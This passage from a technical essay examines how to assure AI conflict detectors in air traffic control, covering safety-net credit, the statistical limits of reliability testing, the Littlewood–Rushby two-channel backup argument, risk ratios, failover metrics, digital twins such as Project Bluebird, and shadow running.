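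The invented figures below show what the rule prevents. Suppose the ordinary service allows one pair of aircraft onto a collision course every million flight hours, its permitted limit, and STCA and TCAS together stop 99 out of 100 of these encounters. Collisions then occur once in 100 million hours. The service introduces an AI detector, controllers come to rely on it, and such encounters become ten times as frequent, at one in 100,000 hours. If the developer counts the safety nets, the rate is one collision in 10 million hours, which looks ten times better than the limit even though collisions are ten times as frequent as before.

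The developer has used up a margin meant for unforeseen failures. A second AI tool could do the same, and each application would look acceptable by itself. The 99% figure could also fall, because the conflicts the AI misses due to a bad track or wrong altitude are the ones the safety nets are least likely to stop.

One objection is that this principle leaves out real protection and could block a useful tool by making the service look more dangerous than it is. That would be a serious problem if a service counted safety nets before a change but not after, so a fair comparison excludes them from both assessments. If the AI detector reduces the number of dangerous encounters that reach STCA, the comparison will show an improvement without any credit for STCA.

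The principle covers only the benefits of safety nets. An assessment must still include their harmful effects, since a nuisance alert can distract a controller and a TCAS command can conflict with a controller's instruction, as it did at Überlingen. It must also cover any change that makes a safety net less effective. A provider that replaced STCA itself with a neural network would therefore have to account for the new system's missed alerts, even though STCA's benefits had never been counted.

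EASA's chapter on mitigation is ambiguous here, because it gives a "safety net" as its example of a "traditional backup system". EASA probably means any trusted system behind the AI, much as researchers use "safety net" for a correction table, but a developer could read the term as permission to rely on STCA. Even if EASA did mean STCA, it does not allow mitigation to fill gaps in the safety assessment. STCA could provide some reassurance about unexplained outputs, but the assessment would still have to show that the service was safe without it.

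The developer therefore needs a backup that performs the same function as the AI detector. This could be a conventional detector that also looks 20 minutes ahead, with its own assurance level and a message that tells controllers when it has taken over. If no such detector is available, the provider can limit traffic to what controllers can manage unaided. STCA alerts can still help the provider monitor the AI. If the number of justified alerts per thousand flight hours rises after the AI enters service, the AI detector and the controllers together are probably missing more conflicts, and the provider should investigate before continuing to rely on the tool.

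## What reliability evidence can and cannot show

Standards specify how rigorously developers should build a detector and its backup, but an assurance level does not measure how often either one fails. Engineers need evidence from tests, simulation or service to quantify reliability.

### How far a clean record goes

Suppose a detector misses a fraction p of all conflicts. Its chance of catching n conflicts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, and rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. When p is small, the answer is

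p ≈ 3/n

To support a miss rate below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 conflicts without a miss. If the detector misses one, they need about 47,000 conflicts in total, with no second miss. If engineers correct the fault, the count starts again because the program has changed.

If the true miss rate were at the upper bound, the next n conflicts would bring three misses on average, so a clean record is weak evidence that an equally long period will also be clean. The table applies the rule to three records from earlier sections.

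| Record without a failure | Setting | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 68 router installations on the FAA's network | Service | 1 in 23 |
| 1,670 automatic recoveries by Auto GCAS | Test flights | 1 in 560 |
| 15 million flight plans in the UK | Service | 1 in 5 million |

The first and third records each ended in a nationwide disruption. The British bound is low for a single flight plan, but it allowed for three failures in the next 15 million plans.

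Littlewood and Rushby (2012) argue in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that a test is valid only if testers pick cases with the same probabilities as in real operation and have a sound way to tell whether each answer is right. They think such tests can give strong evidence for failure rates down to about one in 10,000.

Even a valid test provides little evidence about rare kinds of conflict. If slow overtakings make up one conflict in 1,000, a test set of 30,000 conflicts contains only 30 of them. Detecting all 30 rules out only miss rates above about 10%, so a detector that misses one slow overtaking in 20 could still pass the whole test.

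Collecting the conflicts also takes time. At one real conflict every 33 hours, the rate in the first section's example, a single sector would need 114 years to produce 30,000, and a hundred sectors would need just over a year. A computer that replays one encounter a second could finish in less than nine hours, but the result would depend on how closely the replayed encounters match real traffic.

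### Rates that testing cannot reach

Aircraft certification requires far lower rates than one in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby explain the usual target for catastrophic failures. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, and none of these 100 kinds of failure should happen in the fleet's lifetime, each kind has to be rarer than about one in a billion hours.

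In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm such rates. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, its average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but testing more than ten is usually too expensive. A single failure is also too little data for a reliable estimate.

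Debugging a program until it reaches the target can take impractically long, even if it improves steadily as engineers remove its faults. Butler and Finelli estimated the time for one program, using data from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage of debugging and on 0.08% five faults later. If that trend continued, it would reach the target after engineers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

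Adding a second version of the software doesn't remove this limit on testing. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely produce no joint failure. That is why Butler and Finelli think experiments can disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs but can never establish it at the low failure rates that critical systems need.

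The one exception to the calculation is a system that rarely receives inputs. If it receives one a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach the target in about 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli discount this exception because few real-time systems receive inputs so rarely and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Conflict detection partly fits the exception. The program runs at every radar update, but it can miss a conflict only when there is one, so testers looking for missed alerts can skip the long periods without conflicts.

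Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such figures, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This argument applies well to conflict detectors, because an air traffic service can measure whether a detector misses one conflict in 100 or one in 10,000, and the result should affect how much traffic the service allows. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest".

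### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby showed how to combine two modest claims into a stronger one. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its developers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system does much less and needs no software, so an assessor might believe that its design has no faults.

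The argument replaces the question "how often does the backup fail?" with "does the backup contain any fault that could ever make it fail?" Littlewood and Rushby call a backup without such a fault perfect. Let p_A be the probability that the primary fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Either system can make the reactor safe, so both have to fail for the whole to fail.
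2. A perfect backup never fails, so the whole can fail only if the primary fails and the backup is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the primary does.
4. Whether the backup is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of the primary on one demand reveals nothing more about that fact.
5. The probability that both fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

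With a p_A of 1 in 1,000 and a p_B of 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is valid here because a perfect backup handles every encounter correctly, hard or easy. It isn't valid for two ordinary detectors, because their failure rates both depend on which encounters are hard. The third step also covers the worst case, in which the backup's faults coincide exactly with the primary's.

Developers can estimate p_A by testing the primary. For p_B they need other evidence, such as a simple design, a precise statement of what the backup must do, and a mathematical proof that the program does it. Even a backup with such a proof may be imperfect, because the statement may be wrong. If a test reveals a fault in the backup, the developers can no longer claim that it is perfect and have to replace that channel entirely.

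### Doubts that affect both channels

The fourth step assumes the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice the assessor has only beliefs about them, and evidence about one can change beliefs about the other. If the primary fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the backup's developers may have misunderstood them too.

Suppose an assessor thinks the requirements are equally likely to be clear or confusing. If they are clear, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. If they are confusing, p_A is 0.0018 and p_B is 0.018. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of p_A × p_B is 1.64 in 100,000, whereas multiplying the averages gives 1 in 100,000.

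Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that some shared fault makes both systems fail. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible, cautious value for C, which raises the total in the example to about 2 in 100,000. C limits how far better engineering can lower the total. If developers reduced both p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay just above 1 in 100,000.

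A second method, credited to Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is, they can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 1 in 100 million. This method doesn't need a separate figure for shared faults in the assessor's beliefs, but a 15% doubt is large for such a strong claim.

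The weakest input is p_B, the probability that the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in assigning such a probability, and they chose 1 in 100 to be cautious. Perfection is also an all-or-nothing claim. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax it in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, where the backup need only be "quasi-perfect", meaning that it may fail, but so rarely that the difference hardly matters in practice.

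The bound also assumes that almost nothing connects the two systems. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two of its four engines because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel pumps were controlled by whichever of two computers seemed healthier, but that computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its low-fuel warnings unless both pump computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that designers added this rule to avoid false alarms. A conflict detection system that suppresses the backup's alerts while the primary seems healthy would have the same weakness.

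### Whether the argument works for an AI detector

The argument does not depend on the primary's design, so the primary could be a neural network. The closest-approach formula is an obvious candidate for the backup, because engineers can write it in a few lines and prove that the program calculates it correctly. But the formula misses conflicts in which an aircraft turns. If the backup's task is to warn of every conflict, the backup is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than it would be for the network alone.

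Engineers can narrow the task to conflicts between aircraft that both fly straight. Suppose these make up 80% of conflicts, and the network misses one in 1,000 of every kind. With a p_B of 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000 for straight flight and stays at 1 in 1,000 for the other 20%. Overall, the pair misses at most about one conflict in 4,800, which is nearly five times better than the network alone but far short of the hundredfold gain in the nuclear example. The formula might also catch some of the turning conflicts, but this calculation doesn't count them.

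Bad data adds to that figure. If both detectors receive the same wrong altitude in one conflict in 10,000, the pair will miss at least about one in 10,000, however good the formula and the network are. A backup that can alert by itself also adds its own nuisance alerts, which Littlewood and Rushby count as a separate drawback.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the general approach to AI. They consider testing alone insufficient and want simpler systems, with strong assurance of their own, to guard the AI. The main difficulty they identify is that a guard often needs AI to perceive its surroundings. A self-driving car, for example, has no simple way to find other vehicles. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they add that a system can act safely only if its picture of the world is accurate, and that nobody can assure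 this accuracy when machine learning builds the picture.

Air traffic is a more favourable case than cars. Radar and transponders report aircraft positions without machine learning, so a guard can work from measured positions. The guard still has to predict where the aircraft will go, and a learned detector may do this better. Using cameras to detect aircraft that lack transponders would bring back the difficulty found in cars.

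Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, object to a shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". For conflict detection, their view implies putting more effort into the backup, the data and the traffic limits than into proving the network safe. That is sensible while proofs cover only small networks and narrow properties. The network's performance still needs to be measured, because p_A and the number of conflicts that reach the backup depend on it.

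### Risk ratios and what goes into them

Researchers usually measure the benefit of a collision avoidance system with a risk ratio. This is the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it, over the same encounters. A ratio of 0.1 means the system reduces the risk by 90%.

To calculate the ratio, researchers build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they come close to each other. They draw many encounters from it and simulate each one with and without the system, using assumptions about how pilots respond to commands. The European study of a change to ACAS Xa covered the equivalent of 30 billion flight hours this way. Simulation can cover that many hours because it skips the uneventful ones, which is the exception that Butler and Finelli allowed for.

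The assumption about pilots can matter as much as the system. Suppose a system has a risk ratio of 0.05 when crews obey it and 1 when they ignore it. If one crew in ten ignores it, the overall ratio is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

That is almost three times the ratio for perfect obedience. The result could be worse if crews fly the opposite way, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen.

A single ratio can also hide collisions that the system causes. For example, a system might prevent 97 of 100 near collisions in simulation but cause two in encounters that would otherwise have been safe. Its ratio would be (3 + 2) / 100, or 0.05, the same as for a system that fails to prevent five and causes none. A regulator may judge the two systems differently, so researchers should report unprevented and caused near collisions separately.

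The simulations of the Washington collision correspond to risk ratios below 0.1 for ACAS Xa with a lower altitude limit and below 0.5 for ACAS Xr. These ratios apply only to that encounter.

### Counting alerts and failovers in service

Operational records avoid the assumptions of an encounter model, but they measure nuisance alerts much better than missed conflicts. Detector A from the earlier comparison had 1,998 nuisance alerts and one missed conflict in 100,000 encounters. Its nuisance rate is almost certainly between 1.9% and 2.1%. Its miss rate is much less certain, because one miss among 100 conflicts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to more than 5%. If engineers adjust the detector to reduce nuisance alerts, they will see fewer of them within weeks but may not see a resulting rise in missed conflicts for years.

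This applies to STCA as well as to learned detectors. The count of missed alerts also depends on how analysts define a conflict. An analyst who counts only actual losses of separation leaves out every missed conflict that a controller resolved in time.

By the 3/n rule, a service needs about 300 failovers in a row without a failure to support a success rate of 99%. If the primary fails once a month, reaching that number would take 25 years. Deliberate switchovers provide trials much faster, but they usually start with a healthy primary and good data. A test that counted successful transfers would have recorded the British flight-plan failure as a success, because the secondary took over before it stopped.

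Engineers should measure an AI detector's failover separately for at least three kinds of failure: crashes, loss of data, and silent misses, in which the detector keeps running but misses a conflict. Silent misses are the hardest to handle. If a test consists of 98 crashes and two silent misses, a system that handles every crash but neither miss has a 98% success rate, which would mislead a service mainly worried about silent misses. A better measure is the share of trials in which the controller received a usable warning in time.

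### Digital twins as evidence

A digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system that users can update with data from the original, could expose a learned detector to far more encounters than one sector sees in a year. Project Bluebird, run by the three organisations that developed Agent Mallard, has built a twin of the airspace that London's area control centre handles. The twin uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and is mainly for training and testing AI controllers.

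Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out how the project would show that the twin is realistic enough for that purpose. They use an assurance case, a structured argument that links one main claim to smaller claims and the evidence for each. The argument has four stages:

1. The stored data match the real traffic.
2. The twin's replay of past flights matches the stored data.
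3. The twin's predicted paths match the replay.
4. AI agents receive correct information from the twin, and assessors can measure their performance.

Each stage depends on the ones before it, and separating them helps researchers find the source of an error. For example, if the predicted path is wrong but the replay is right, the fault lies in the predictor. The replay itself loses some detail because it updates aircraft only every six seconds and treats an instruction to fly at a given speed "or greater" as one to fly at exactly that speed.

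The third stage matters most for conflict detection, because a test of a detector is only as good as the simulated paths the detector has to predict. The twin's predictor corrects a standard model of aircraft performance using what it has learned from recorded flights, and produces a range of possible paths. Keane and colleagues compared these ranges with records of Boeing 737-800 descents held back from training. For the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent, the average shift needed to make the simulated distribution match the real one was about 32 seconds. In that time, an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses more than 1,000 feet, the vertical separation minimum. The comparison is between groups of flights, so individual predictions aren't necessarily 32 seconds out, but it shows how precise a twin would have to be before its simulated near misses were useful evidence.

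Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for that comparison. They consider whether the distributions look similar and whether the model is improving. They do not yet claim to have assured the twin, even for training and testing, and their main claim covers accuracy and fidelity, not safety. They say an assurance case for operational use would need stricter thresholds, a search for ways the system can fail, and measures of the worst outcomes instead of averages.

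The twin also leaves out some of the traffic that would be hardest for a detector. Its data exclude military, police and emergency flights, and it can't yet reproduce holding patterns or instructions that take effect only at a certain point on the route. A test in the twin therefore can't show whether a detector can handle an emergency descent through other aircraft's levels.

Researchers can add rare encounters artificially. Bluebird uses large language models to generate requested scenarios, such as two aircraft in trail with a third crossing their tracks. After feedback on its errors, GPT-5 met every requirement in tests with aircraft that should not interact, on a simplified grid with points 20 nautical miles apart. Generated scenarios can reveal faults, but researchers can't apply the 3/n rule to them without knowing how often each kind occurs in real traffic. If a detector fails in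 one of every 50 slow overtakings in the twin, the effect on overall risk depends on how often slow overtakings occur in real traffic, which the generator cannot determine.

### Running in the shadow of live traffic

Shadow running tests the new detector on live data instead of artificial traffic. Its alerts go to a log rather than the controller's screen, so a mistake can't affect an aircraft. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of about 240 aviation professionals, recommends running AI alongside existing methods at first and comparing the results before relying on it. The paper is about AI in safety management, but the advice fits conflict detection too. Bluebird has recently gained access to live data and plans a shadow trial of a real sector.

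In such a trial, controllers keep changing the outcome. Suppose the shadow detector logs a conflict 15 minutes ahead, the controller turns one of the aircraft five minutes later, and the two aircraft pass 9 miles apart. The alert may have been right, or the aircraft might have passed safely anyway. To find out, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the turn, so the result again depends on a predictor like the twin's. Missed conflicts are also hard to identify, because the controller may have resolved them before separation was lost.

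Controllers don't use the detector during shadow running, so shadow running also can't show whether they would notice its alerts, rely on it too much or keep enough spare capacity to work without it. It doesn't fully test a failover either, because controllers are already working with the old system when the new one fails.

Changing traffic limits how long reliability results remain valid. Suppose a detector misses one in 10,000 ordinary conflicts and one in 100 slow overtakings. If overtakings make up one conflict in 1,000, it misses about one conflict in 9,100 overall. If new routes raise their share to one in 20, the same program misses about one in 1,700. Bluebird's predictor was trained on flights between July and September 2019, so Keane and colleagues would need to check it against later traffic and other seasons before relying on it more widely.

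To catch such changes, Keane and colleagues propose that the twin warn its AI agents when live traffic falls outside the range of the twin's data, so that the agents in a future operational system could hand back control. They also propose comparing predictions with actual flights, but describe this as a lagging indicator because it reveals an error only after the flight has diverged from the prediction. Retraining the detector on the new traffic would correct known errors but also create a new program with no reliability record of its own. If a service needed a year of shadow running to collect 30,000 conflicts but retrained every six months, each version would be replaced before its test was complete.
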